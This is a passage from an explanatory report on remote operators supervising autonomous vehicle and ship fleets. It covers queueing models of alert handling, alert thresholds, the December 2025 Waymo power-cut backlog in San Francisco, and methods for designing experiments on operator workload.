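The chance that a request waits longer than a time *t* before she starts on it is

ρe^(−(μ − λ)*t*)

If an operator can answer 60 requests an hour (μ) and receives 30 (λ), her utilisation (ρ) is 0.5. The chance of a request waiting more than a minute is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or 30 per cent, and the average wait, ρ/(μ − λ), is one minute. If she receives 54 an hour, an increase of 80 per cent, her utilisation rises to 0.9 and the average wait to nine minutes.

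The formula holds under these assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Answer times vary in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short ones and a few long ones.
- One operator takes the requests in order of arrival, and every request stays in the queue until she answers it.
- She starts on the next request as soon as she is free, and works at the same speed however busy she is.
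- Requests arrive more slowly than she can answer them. Otherwise the queue keeps growing.

No control room meets all of these conditions, but the model is good enough to show how the alert threshold and the number of vehicles affect each other.

### One operator with 4, 10 or 16 vehicles

In this invented example, each vehicle meets 10 doubtful events an hour, and 5 per cent of them need help. The software that decides whether to alert the operator has a d′ of 2. The operator takes 60 seconds on average to answer an alert and must begin within 60 seconds of receiving it. The operator sees only the events that trigger an alert and answers every one correctly, so an event that needs help goes wrong only if the software sends no alert or the operator begins too late.

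In an example with 10 vehicles, an alert criterion of c = 0 lies midway between the two bell curves, one standard deviation from the centre of each.

1. The software sends an alert in 84.1 per cent of the cases that need help and in 15.9 per cent of those that don't.
2. Ten vehicles meet 100 doubtful events an hour, of which 5 need help and 95 don't. That gives 5 × 0.841 = 4.2 true alerts and 95 × 0.159 = 15.1 false ones, so λ is 19.3 an hour.
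3. The operator can answer 60 an hour, so ρ is 19.3/60, or 0.32.
4. One minute is 1/60 of an hour, so (μ − λ)*t* is 40.7/60, or 0.68. The chance that an alert waits more than a minute is 0.32 × e^(−0.68), or 16.3 per cent.
5. A case gets help in time if the software sends an alert and the operator starts within the minute. The chance of both is 0.841 × (1 − 0.163), or 70.4 per cent.

She therefore misses about 30 per cent of the cases that need intervention. Roughly 16 percentage points come from cases with no alert, and 14 from cases she reaches too late. The same steps give the rest of the table.

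| Share of needed cases missed | c = −0.5 (many alerts) | c = 0 | c = +0.5 (few alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 vehicles | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 10 vehicles | 41% | 30% | 36% |
| 16 vehicles | 84% | 42% | 39% |

With 4 vehicles, the lowest threshold is best. The operator is busy only 23 per cent of the time, so she has time to look at false alerts. With 16 vehicles, the same threshold keeps her busy 91 per cent of the time. The software fails to flag only 7 per cent of the cases that need help, but she reaches the alerts for another 77 per cent too late.

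The best threshold becomes stricter as vehicles are added. Its c is about −0.5 for 4 vehicles, 0 for 10 and +0.3 for 16, based on trying values between the columns. If a company tuned its alerts in a trial with 4 vehicles per operator and then moved to 16 without changing them, it would go from missing one in six of the cases that need intervention to missing five in six, even with software and staff as good as before.

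A better threshold recovers only part of the loss. Even at the best setting for each fleet, the share of interventions missed rises from 16 to 30 to 38 per cent as the fleet grows. The example also leaves out the problem, described earlier, that false alerts make operators less willing to respond. With 10 vehicles, 14 per cent of alerts are true at the lowest threshold and 35 per cent at the highest, so accounting for distrust would further favour higher thresholds.

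### How real requests differ from the model

The table's figure of 84 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that every request stays in the queue. In that case, the operator spends most of her time on requests that are already too late to help, while newer ones expire waiting. If each request left the queue as soon as it became too late, the shares missed with 16 vehicles would be 35, 31 and 37 per cent instead of 84, 42 and 39. The best threshold would still become stricter as the fleet grew, but by much less.

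A control centre can get some of that improvement by moving expired requests to a separate list. It can't delete them, because a vehicle that stopped when nobody answered still needs someone to get it going again, and may be in the way until then. That can often wait for a quiet moment, so operators can first answer the requests that are still within their one-minute limit.

Other differences make the model too pessimistic. A vehicle waiting for an answer usually doesn't send new requests, which limits the queue in a small fleet. Some vehicles solve the problem while they wait, as Waymo says its cars try to do. If all answers took the same time, the average wait would be half as long, because no long answers would hold up the queue.

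Uneven demand, by contrast, raises the share of needed cases that are missed. Suppose the operator with 10 vehicles and c = 0 gets the same number of requests over a shift, but they all come in alternate hours, at twice the usual rate. Her average utilisation is still 32 per cent, but in the busy hours it is 64 per cent. All the needed cases now fall in those hours, so the share missed rises from 30 to 54 per cent. A centre should therefore do this calculation for its busiest hour, since an average over the day can hide most of the misses.

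### Busy operators are slower to respond

The queue model assumes that the operator works at a constant speed. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, replaced this assumption with measurements from an experiment in which 74 people supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. They recorded how long vehicles waited because the operator was slow to turn her attention to them. These waits were longer when the operator's utilisation was higher.

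They then added this relation to a discrete event simulation, a program that steps from one event to the next (a vehicle needs help, the operator becomes free) and draws the times at random from realistic ranges. The simulation reproduced the experiment more accurately than one without the relation, and made better predictions for different teams of vehicles. The experiment does not fully establish that the relation is causal, because problems may also be harder when the operator is busy. This matters less for predicting waits than for deciding how to reduce them.

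If operators respond more slowly when they are busier, the share missed rises more at low thresholds. In the invented example with 10 vehicles, the operator might take 10 seconds to turn to a new request at c = 0, where she is busy 32 per cent of the time, and 30 seconds at c = −0.5, where she is busy 57 per cent of the time. These delays use up part of the one-minute window, so the share missed rises from 30 to 31 per cent at c = 0 and from 41 to 49 per cent at c = −0.5.

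A simulation can also cover what the simple formula can't, such as which vehicle the operator chooses to help first. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built one from four measured patterns: how a vehicle behaves with the operator's help, how it behaves without it, how long the operator takes to switch between vehicles, and which one they pick. The model used data from one condition of a 64-person study and predicted reasonably well the effects of changing the display or giving the vehicles more autonomy. Crandall and Cummings also found that people with eight vehicles often took on more than they could manage and realised it too late, which is a reason not to set fleet sizes by asking operators how many they can handle.

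Cummings and Mitchell write that several studies found operators who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. They cite three sources, one of them Cummings's own earlier work on operator capacity. In the six-ship schedule, a 70 per cent limit would leave 42 minutes an hour for visits, enough for four ships.

The figure is useful as a warning but not very reliable as an exact limit. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that utilisation is a coarse measure that lumps different kinds of work together. An operator who spends 60 per cent of her time on hard problems may be closer to her limit than one who spends 75 per cent on easy ones. Low utilisation does not guarantee good performance either, because bored operators also lose track of the situation.

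More importantly, the 70 per cent ceiling on utilisation is about how well the operator works, not how long vehicles wait. If answers take one minute and vehicles can wait only one minute, 52 per cent of requests to an operator at 70 per cent utilisation would wait too long. To keep that below 5 per cent, the operator could be busy only about 12 per cent of the time. If vehicles could wait ten minutes, only 3.5 per cent of requests would be late at 70 per cent utilisation. The ceiling is therefore a sensible planning figure when vehicles can wait many times as long as an answer takes, but it is far too high for urgent requests to a single operator.

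### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. These requests are normally rare and unrelated to each other, but that evening hundreds of cars had the same reason to send one.

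Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed figures in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above normal and responses slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back.

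The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the city's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 63 or 64, people had to retrieve the car by hand.

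These figures don't show how many cars were waiting for an assistant or how long their requests waited. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that without an expert review it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic. The best-known waiting time from that night is the 53 minutes an emergency dispatcher spent on hold, but that was on Waymo's telephone line for first responders, which is a separate queue. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called that line 31 times.

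The delays did harm. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose ten assistants share 100 cars, and each answer takes a minute. The assistants can give ten answers a minute, so each car can get one every ten minutes. In the invented example with c = 0, a car asks only about once every half hour, so the assistants have plenty of spare capacity. Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask after four minutes of driving. Each car then drives for four minutes and stands for six, so about 60 of the 100 are standing still at any moment. If the cars asked after eight minutes of driving instead, only a little over 20 would be standing still.

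Stopped cars can also create more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed from pictures of the night that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before another could move. A system that treats each car as a separate problem would handle this badly. Smith also suspects, from observing the wider industry, that poor methods of sorting and reassigning requests can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause, though he makes clear that this is speculation in Waymo's case.

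He also discusses what counts as stopping safely. In a *safe stop*, a vehicle that gets no help brings itself to a low-risk state, which regulators call a minimal risk condition. A car has arguably not reached that state if it pauses in a moving lane in a way no human driver would. If vehicles could always make a safe stop while they waited for help, a late answer would cause a delay but would rarely be dangerous.

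### Fewer requests, or more people to answer them

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, calling the incident an "operational management failure". He did not think the cars' software had failed. Missy Cummings, the first author of the fan-out experiment, concluded that governments should regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

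Waymo's explanation is similar to the conclusion of the worked example. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the power cut, the company says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which suggests that many of their requests for confirmation were false alerts, which operators could handle when the fleet was small.

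Waymo's main change is that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more evidence that a signal is dark, so they send fewer requests. This is better than raising the alert threshold because it gives the car new information. It could still lead to more missed alerts if a car relies on that information at an intersection where it should have sent a request, and Waymo has published nothing that would show whether this happens.

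Waymo also added an internal alarm that sounds when requests about dark traffic signals surge. On the day of the power cut, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Company representatives told the March hearing that Waymo had introduced a system for prioritizing operational problems, given its hotline staff more training and improved staffing during major incidents, but they would not say how many people it had added.

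Groups of cars have got stuck at the same time since then. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio district after the fireworks of 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets on 18 November. Neither report mentions a backlog of requests, so these events don't test the new measures directly. In November, Waymo tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Taking vehicles off the road before a predictable surge reduces the assistants' load without changing the alert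 threshold. This works for forecast storms and public holidays, but not for unpredictable events such as a substation fire.

### A shared pool or a fixed group of vehicles

So far, each operator in the worked example has supervised her own vehicles. A company can instead put all requests into one queue and send each one to whichever operator is free. Erlang C, the standard formula for several operators sharing a queue, gives these results for the invented example.

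| Share of needed cases missed | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators with 10 vehicles each | 41% | 30% | 36% |
| 10 operators sharing 100 vehicles | 7% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 operators with 16 vehicles each | 84% | 42% | 39% |
| 10 operators sharing 160 vehicles | 32% | 16% | 31% |

With fixed groups, one operator can have three vehicles waiting while her neighbour has none. In a pool of ten operators, a request waits only if all ten are busy. With 100 vehicles, this is so rare that nearly all the remaining misses are cases that triggered no alert, and the lowest of the three thresholds is again the best. Pooling therefore changes the best alert threshold as well as the waiting time. Even a pool of two operators sharing 20 vehicles misses only 19 per cent of needed cases at c = 0, compared with 30 per cent when each operator has her own ten.

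Pooling also makes the 70 per cent ceiling on utilisation more relevant, because operators in a large pool are likely to become tired or overloaded before queueing becomes a problem. At 70 per cent utilisation, a lone operator in the example would start late on 52 per cent of requests, but a pool of ten would start late on only about 1 per cent.

The disadvantage of pooling is that an operator knows nothing about a vehicle until its request appears. Cummings and Mitchell call the time she needs to rebuild her picture of the situation *cognitive reorientation*. They could not measure it separately, because a mouse click doesn't show when an operator has understood the situation. If reorientation takes 30 seconds, each answer takes 90 seconds and a request can spend only 30 seconds in the queue. The pool of ten with 100 vehicles would still be late for only about 0.5 per cent of requests at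 c = 0. If reorientation takes longer than the window, every answer is too late, however many operators are free. That is a serious possibility for ships, since a shore operator may need minutes to catch up.

A pool also leaves nobody responsible for noticing trouble that triggers no alert, whereas an operator with a fixed group looks at each ship regularly. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment, so where operators are supposed to monitor, losing those regular checks could add more waiting time than the shorter queue saves.

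MUNIN's plan for a shore centre combines the two. Each operator is assigned six ships. Every five operators, who together cover 30 ships, share a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and a relief operator, who has a workstation for six ships. The relief operator can take over a ship when its assigned operator is busy, while the other operators keep watching ships they already know. One relief operator for 30 ships is enough when one or two ships are in difficulty at once, but not when a storm affects ten.

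Pooling has fewer drawbacks for robotaxi assistants, who only answer requests. Waymo's agents take requests from the whole fleet, so a surge in one city lengthens the queue for all the others unless the company reserves some agents for those cities or answers their requests first. Assigning agents to specific cities would confine the delay to the city with the surge, but waits would be longer on ordinary days.

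## Designing a test of how workload changes the errors

A company that wants to move from four vehicles per operator to twelve needs to know how many more interventions its operators will miss and how many more unnecessary ones they will make. The queue calculation gives a rough estimate of late responses, but it assumes that a busy operator judges each case as well as an idle one. Testing that assumption requires an experiment with people.

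Published experiments often don't settle how workload changes the errors. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a university project for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed about 100 papers on supervising several drones. Very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft, and the most common measures were participants' ratings of their own workload, trust and awareness. Most participants had no drone pilot's certificate, and trials were often too short to model workload.

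The protocol below is for a simulator, where the researcher decides when each vehicle gets into trouble. It starts from a set of cases that experts have labelled as needing an intervention or not.

### Vary one kind of load at a time

Extra vehicles usually bring three changes at once. The operator has more vehicles to keep track of, more events per hour, and more events that overlap. The remedies differ, because a better display may help someone who loses track of twelve vehicles but not someone who copes until three of them need her together. Five conditions can separate the three:

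| Condition | Vehicles | Events per hour | Timing of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 12 | One at a time |
| More vehicles | 12 | 12 | One at a time |
| More events | 4 | 36 | One at a time |
| More overlap | 4 | 12 | Three at once |
| Full fleet | 12 | 36 | Random |

Each of the middle three conditions differs from the baseline in one respect. The full fleet is what the company would have if it tripled the number of vehicles and each vehicle produced as many events as before. If each event takes a minute to handle, the operator is busy 20 per cent of the time at 12 events an hour and 60 per cent at 36.

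Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, varied workload while keeping fleet size constant. Each pilot supervised 12 simulated delivery drones in every trial, and temporary no-fly zones blocked the routes of either two or four of them. But blocking four drones instead of two doubled both the total number of new routes the pilot had to plan and the number needed at once. Separating these two factors would require a third condition, with four drones blocked one after another.

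The test should include overlap as a separate condition because a single fault can cause it. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) report that engineers on one ferry described blackouts that set off hundreds of alarms at once, after usually uneventful crossings of 10 to 30 minutes.

Everything except workload should stay the same across conditions, including the time window, the alert settings, the difficulty of the cases and the share of them that need an intervention. If a larger share of cases needed an intervention in the busier conditions, operators would probably intervene more readily for that reason alone.

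People differ a lot, so each participant should do all five conditions, in an order that varies between people. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished. They named its colour and rated their workload. They tended to report more workload for a swarm of a given size if the previous swarm had been slightly larger than if it had been slightly smaller, although their accuracy hardly changed. When the size changed by eight drones, this difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy was lower after an increase and higher after a decrease. A test that always moves from few vehicles to many would therefore mix the effect of load with the effect of order. Ten orders are enough for each of the five conditions to follow every other equally often, so 30 participants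 would give three per order.

### Measure workload in more than one way

The researcher sets the load, so comparing errors between conditions can show its effect without measuring how hard the operator was working. Workload measures help to explain the effect.

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the 16 experiments on which it is based. After a run, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. In the original version, they also pick the more important scale in each of the 15 pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. Suppose an operator's six ratings are 80, 10, 70, 40, 60 and 30, and the weights are 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The weighted score is 970/15, or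 about 65. The plain average, known as Raw TLX, is about 48.

A test can use either the weighted or the raw version of the NASA-TLX but shouldn't mix them. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less, and sometimes equally sensitive. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, say that the raw version is now recommended. They also point out that the performance scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, which can lead to mistakes.

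There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. People rate a task partly by comparison with what they have just done, so it helps to give everyone the same very easy run and very hard run before the test. The steps on the scale may not be equal, and *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* objects to combining the six ratings into one number. Reporting the ratings separately avoids that objection and shows whether the problem was, say, time pressure or frustration.

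One rating also has to cover the whole run, so an hour with five frantic minutes might get the same score as an hour of steady work. Babaei and colleagues say it is unclear how much the peak, the average and the total workload each contribute to the rating. Asking a single question every few minutes would reveal the peaks, but it would also interrupt the operator.

A *secondary task* measures spare capacity. The participant might press a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower presses suggest that the vehicles are taking up more attention. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) explain in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that this can detect a growing load while the main task is still going well. But the extra task adds load of its own, and some participants will neglect the vehicles to do it. A visual task also interferes more with reading the charts than an auditory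 one does. The researcher should tell participants that the vehicles come first, and include some runs without the secondary task to check whether it causes misses.

Eye trackers and heart monitors record continuously without requiring the operator to do anything. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, used pupil size and gaze to detect a reduction in workload. Pupils also narrow in brighter light, so a brighter screen can look like an easier task. A steadier interval between heartbeats is usually taken as a sign of high workload, but Matthews and colleagues cite simulator studies in which the interval became more variable as the task got harder. In another study they describe, workload ratings and the readings from five physiological sensors were largely unrelated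 to one another. A single sensor is therefore weak evidence of workload, but an eye tracker is still worth having because it shows whether the operator looked at a vehicle before the deadline.

Utilisation can be calculated from the simulator's logs without extra measurements, and Donmez and colleagues used it as a moment-to-moment substitute for workload. However, logs of mouse clicks don't capture time spent thinking, and utilisation depends on the operator as well as the task. An operator who takes two minutes over each event will be busy twice as long as one who takes one minute. Because utilisation partly reflects how well the operator copes, it shouldn't replace the planned number of events as the measure of load.

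### Test what the operator knows

Situation awareness means noticing what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. It can suffer as workload rises. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent in a task with unmanned vehicles.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests situation awareness directly. The simulation freezes at a random moment, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions, such as which ship is closest to another vessel and which will have to turn next. The analyst then checks the answers against the simulator's records. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, note that this can't work in a real mission, because it interrupts the job and nobody knows the correct answers in advance.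 Even in a simulator, a freeze spoils the response time for any case in progress and gives the operator a rest. It is better to run SAGAT separately from the runs used to measure error rates.

When a participant supervises several vehicles, a wrong answer can show what kind of mistake they made. The mariners Man and Persson interviewed worry about "carryover", in which an operator applies an assumption about one vessel to another. A participant who is asked about ship A and gives the correct answer for ship B has probably made this mistake.

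The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, uses ratings after the run. Three questions cover the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was), four cover the attention the operator had to supply, and three cover understanding. The overall score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

SART is quick and doesn't interrupt the task, but people can't report what they never noticed. The two officers who steered into close-quarters situations in the Norwegian simulator thought they had handled the encounter adequately, so they would presumably have rated their understanding highly. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured what people knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence.

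SART also overlaps with NASA-TLX. In an experiment by the same researchers, 18 people monitored simulated cars and drones, and the correlation between SART's demand ratings and NASA-TLX workload ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. If a test finds that SART awareness falls as NASA-TLX workload rises, this may be partly because both scales measure demand. SART's understanding ratings overlap less with NASA-TLX and are the most useful part to report.

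### Why a high rating does not explain a miss

Matthews and colleagues list ten performance measures from studies with 101 to 342 participants each. Higher NASA-TLX workload was reliably associated with worse performance on only four of them. In a simulated mission with a ground vehicle, people who reported more workload detected slightly fewer changes in the scene but identified threats about as well as people who reported less.

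Workload ratings can diverge from performance for several reasons. An operator may keep up by trying harder, which raises the rating and leaves the errors unchanged. A long, dull watch can feel exhausting even though little happens. If the display doesn't show an approaching vessel, trying harder won't help the operator see it. An absorbing task can even raise both workload and performance.

When operators rate their workload after a run, someone who has just let a ship run aground may rate the run as more demanding because of the accident. Babaei and colleagues warn that failure can raise perceived workload, and that high workload can also lead to failure. The rating also doesn't measure workload in the minute when the miss happened.

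Comparing randomly ordered conditions avoids this problem, since a miss can't change a schedule that the researcher set beforehand. For individual misses, the analyst can record how many other events were waiting when the time window opened, but that count can't prove that load caused a particular miss. If operators miss 10 per cent of needed cases in the baseline and 30 per cent with the full fleet, about two-thirds of the full-fleet misses are in excess of the baseline rate, but the analyst can't tell from the data which ones they are.

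### Choose the participants and prepare them

Novices are easy to recruit and can show how well people maintain attention when events coincide. But they don't know the collision rules or what an ordinary crossing looks like, so their results are poor evidence of how well working operators will judge an encounter. They may also intervene at different times, as in the tunnel experiment, where novices acted earlier than experts. People who play a lot of video games may be unusually quick with the controls, so a sample with many gamers could make twelve vehicles seem easier to supervise than they are.

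Licensed officers understand the traffic, but most have never supervised several ships at once, and they are too scarce to use in a faulty test. Chandarana and colleagues recruited twelve qualified pilots and had to discard the data from the first two because of inconsistencies in the scenarios. It makes sense to find such faults with novices, then run the final test with people who have the qualifications the job will require.

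Practice should continue until scores stop improving. Crandall and Cummings found that participants developed their own rules for which vehicle to help first over several practice missions, and that these rules differed from person to person. If participants are still developing their rules when scoring begins, the results will mix the effects of learning with those of workload. A fixed standard, such as two practice runs in a row without improvement, is safer than asking people whether they feel ready.

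The briefing can also bias the results. Participants who are told to expect failures will watch more closely and intervene more readily than operators on an ordinary shift. A neutral briefing would say that the vehicles usually manage alone and that the participant should step in whenever one seems to need help. Participants will still suspect that the test includes failures, and after the first one they will expect more. Because the first failure is the least expected, it should come after a long quiet period, before the five conditions begin, and the analyst should report it separately. Each participant can provide only one response to a first failure, so even if all 30 caught it, the true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

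### Decide how many people and cases

If an operator's true hit rate is *p* and she faces *n* cases that need intervention, the standard error of her measured hit rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a hit rate of 0.8 and 10 cases, this is √(0.16/10), or about 0.13. She could easily score anything from 0.6 to 1.0, so 10 cases give only a rough estimate of one operator's hit rate.

| Standard error of the hit rate | 10 needed cases each | 20 needed cases each |
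|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| Average of 30 equally good people | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Average of 30 people who differ | 0.029 | 0.024 |

The last row assumes that people's true hit rates have a standard deviation of 0.1. In that case, doubling the number of people reduces the standard error more than doubling the number of cases per person. Sixty people with 10 cases each would give a standard error of 0.020.

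The company mainly wants to know how the errors differ between two workloads. If 30 people each face 10 cases that need an intervention at each workload, the test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 per cent. With 20 such cases, it could detect a fall of about 7 points. These figures assume that workload affects everyone equally, so the real test should be somewhat larger.

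The situations also need to be varied. If some are much easier than others, and their hit rates have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 10 situations has a standard error of 0.063 from this source alone. Recruiting more people does not reduce it. Using matched versions of the same situations at every load, with different maps and ship names, removes most of this error from the comparison between loads.

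A small test can easily miss a real effect. Wang and colleagues report that a vibrating vest improved awareness without increasing workload, but they calculated that their test had less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting a workload effect of the size they observed. Giving the range of effects consistent with the data is more informative than saying that a difference was not significant.

Realistic base rates make the test much longer. If one event in four needs an intervention, collecting 10 such events takes 3 hours and 20 minutes in each condition with 12 events an hour, and 67 minutes in each condition with 36. The five conditions together take about 12 hours per person, spread over several days. If one event in a hundred needs an intervention, they take about 305 hours per person, or nearly eight working weeks.

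Most researchers therefore make trouble common, which also makes participants more ready to intervene than they would be in service. One way around this is to estimate d′ from the dense test and readiness to intervene from a few long, mostly quiet shifts. Quiet shifts contain few cases that need intervention but many harmless ones, so they give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If d′ is 2 in the dense test and operators intervene in 2 per cent of harmless cases on quiet shifts, the formulas from the first section imply a hit rate of only 48 per cent. The real figure could be lower if bored operators stop looking at the vehicles.

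### Analyse the results

The analyst calculates d′ and c for each person at each load, using the log-linear correction, and then averages them across people. A lower d′ at high load suggests poorer judgement, and a higher c suggests greater reluctance to act.

Both d′ and c can also change because the operator never looked at some cases. An operator with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 intervenes in 84 per cent of the cases that need it and 16 per cent of those that don't. If under high load she looks at only 70 per cent of cases in time, but judges those as before, her rates fall to 59 and 11 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.45 and a c of 0.50. She seems to have become less able to tell the cases apart and more reluctant to intervene, although neither is true. The analyst should therefore report the share of cases the operator looked at in time, and calculate d′ and c again for those cases alone.

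Response times need similar care, because a missed case has none. Suppose the window is 60 seconds, and an operator responds to five needed cases in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 55 seconds at low load. At high load she responds to three, in 25, 30 and 40 seconds, and misses two. If we average only the cases she answered, she looks faster at high load, with a mean of 32 seconds instead of 35. We should instead count the missed cases as *censored*, meaning we know only that a response would have taken more than 60 seconds. The median is then 30 seconds at low load and 40 at high load. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, extends this to larger samples and to windows of different lengths. It isn't suitable for cases in which the operator looked and decided not to act, since more time might not have changed her mind. The time to her first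 look is a better measure for those cases.

Finally, 300 decisions by 30 people are not 300 independent pieces of evidence, because one careless participant can contribute ten related misses. With the differences between people assumed above, they are worth about 190. A *multilevel model* allows for this by giving each person and each situation its own adjustment. The signal detection formulas fit into such a model easily:

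*z*(probability of intervening) = −*k* + d′ × *N*

Here *N* is 1 if the case needs an intervention and 0 if it doesn't, and *k* is the cut-off. The model estimates an average *k* and d′ for each condition, along with the adjustments for people and situations. As before, c is *k* − d′/2. Because the model uses all the cases together, it works better than separate calculations when someone has a perfect score on only a few cases.

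The researcher should write down the main comparison before collecting data, for example the share of needed interventions missed with the full fleet versus the baseline. Comparing four conditions with the baseline on six measures gives 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent level about one of them would look significant even if workload had no effect.

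## What experiments found as vehicles were added

Suppose an operator catches 84 per cent of the cases that need her intervention when she supervises one ship, but only 69 per cent when she supervises six. The extra ships may have made her worse at judging cases, more reluctant to step in, or too busy to look at every case in time. Any of these could produce the same drop in the hit rate, but each would affect the false-alarm rate differently.

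| Why the hit rate fell from 84% to 69% | False-alarm rate (16% with one ship) |
|---|---|
| She judges cases less well (d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.5) | 16% |
| She waits for stronger evidence (c rises from 0 to 0.5) | 7% |
| She doesn't look at 18% of cases in time | 13% |

Counting only misses can't distinguish these explanations. Even when false alarms are counted too, reliably distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent from one of 16 per cent would take more than 2,000 harmless cases at each fleet size, so it is much easier to record where the operator looked. Most experiments that added vehicles measured delay or misses and included no harmless cases. They provide good evidence that people respond later, some evidence that they stop looking at part of the fleet, and almost no evidence about whether their judgement or readiness to act changes.

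### When two vehicles need help at once

The clearest measurements of delay come from drone pilots. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty pilots control one, three and five simulated drones in separate 40-minute runs. The pilots sent the drones to circle over survey areas and had to keep them clear of other aircraft. Software sounded an alert when another aircraft was on course to come too close, and showed which headings and altitudes were safe.

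Pilots took an average of 12.1 seconds from the alert to the first avoiding manoeuvre with one drone, 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five. Most of the increase seems to come from moments when two drones had conflicts at the same time. Pilots usually dealt first with the drone already on the main display. They took 15.1 seconds to respond to a conflict on another drone if it was the only conflict, and 29.9 seconds if they dealt with a different one first.

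The software coloured a heading yellow if it would lead to a loss of safe separation in 25 to 55 seconds, so a 30-second response takes up more than half of even the longest warning. Pilots' average response times had a standard deviation of about 9 seconds, so a few pilots probably averaged 40 seconds or more.

Even so, the pilots mostly kept their drones safely separated, including when they had five. But their efficiency at the survey work fell drastically as the number of drones rose. They seem to have put safety ahead of the survey, which is a sensible choice, but a test that scored only separation would have missed the drop in efficiency.

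The experiment could hardly have shown anything but delay, because every scripted conflict needed a manoeuvre and pilots had no harmless ones to leave alone. Each run also contained six conflicts regardless of how many drones the pilot had, whereas in service five drones would probably meet about five times as many as one. If each drone met six conflicts at random times in 40 minutes, the chance of another starting during a 15-second response would rise from 4 per cent with one drone to 17 per cent with five. The slow responses that were exceptional in the simulator would then be fairly common.

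In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested the most demanding case, in which every vehicle asks for help at once. Twenty-three participants with no experience of remote control guided simulated self-driving cars through motorway roadworks. In each run, one to four cars requested help, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Depending on the run, participants chose from paths the software suggested, placed points for the car to follow, or drew its path with the mouse.

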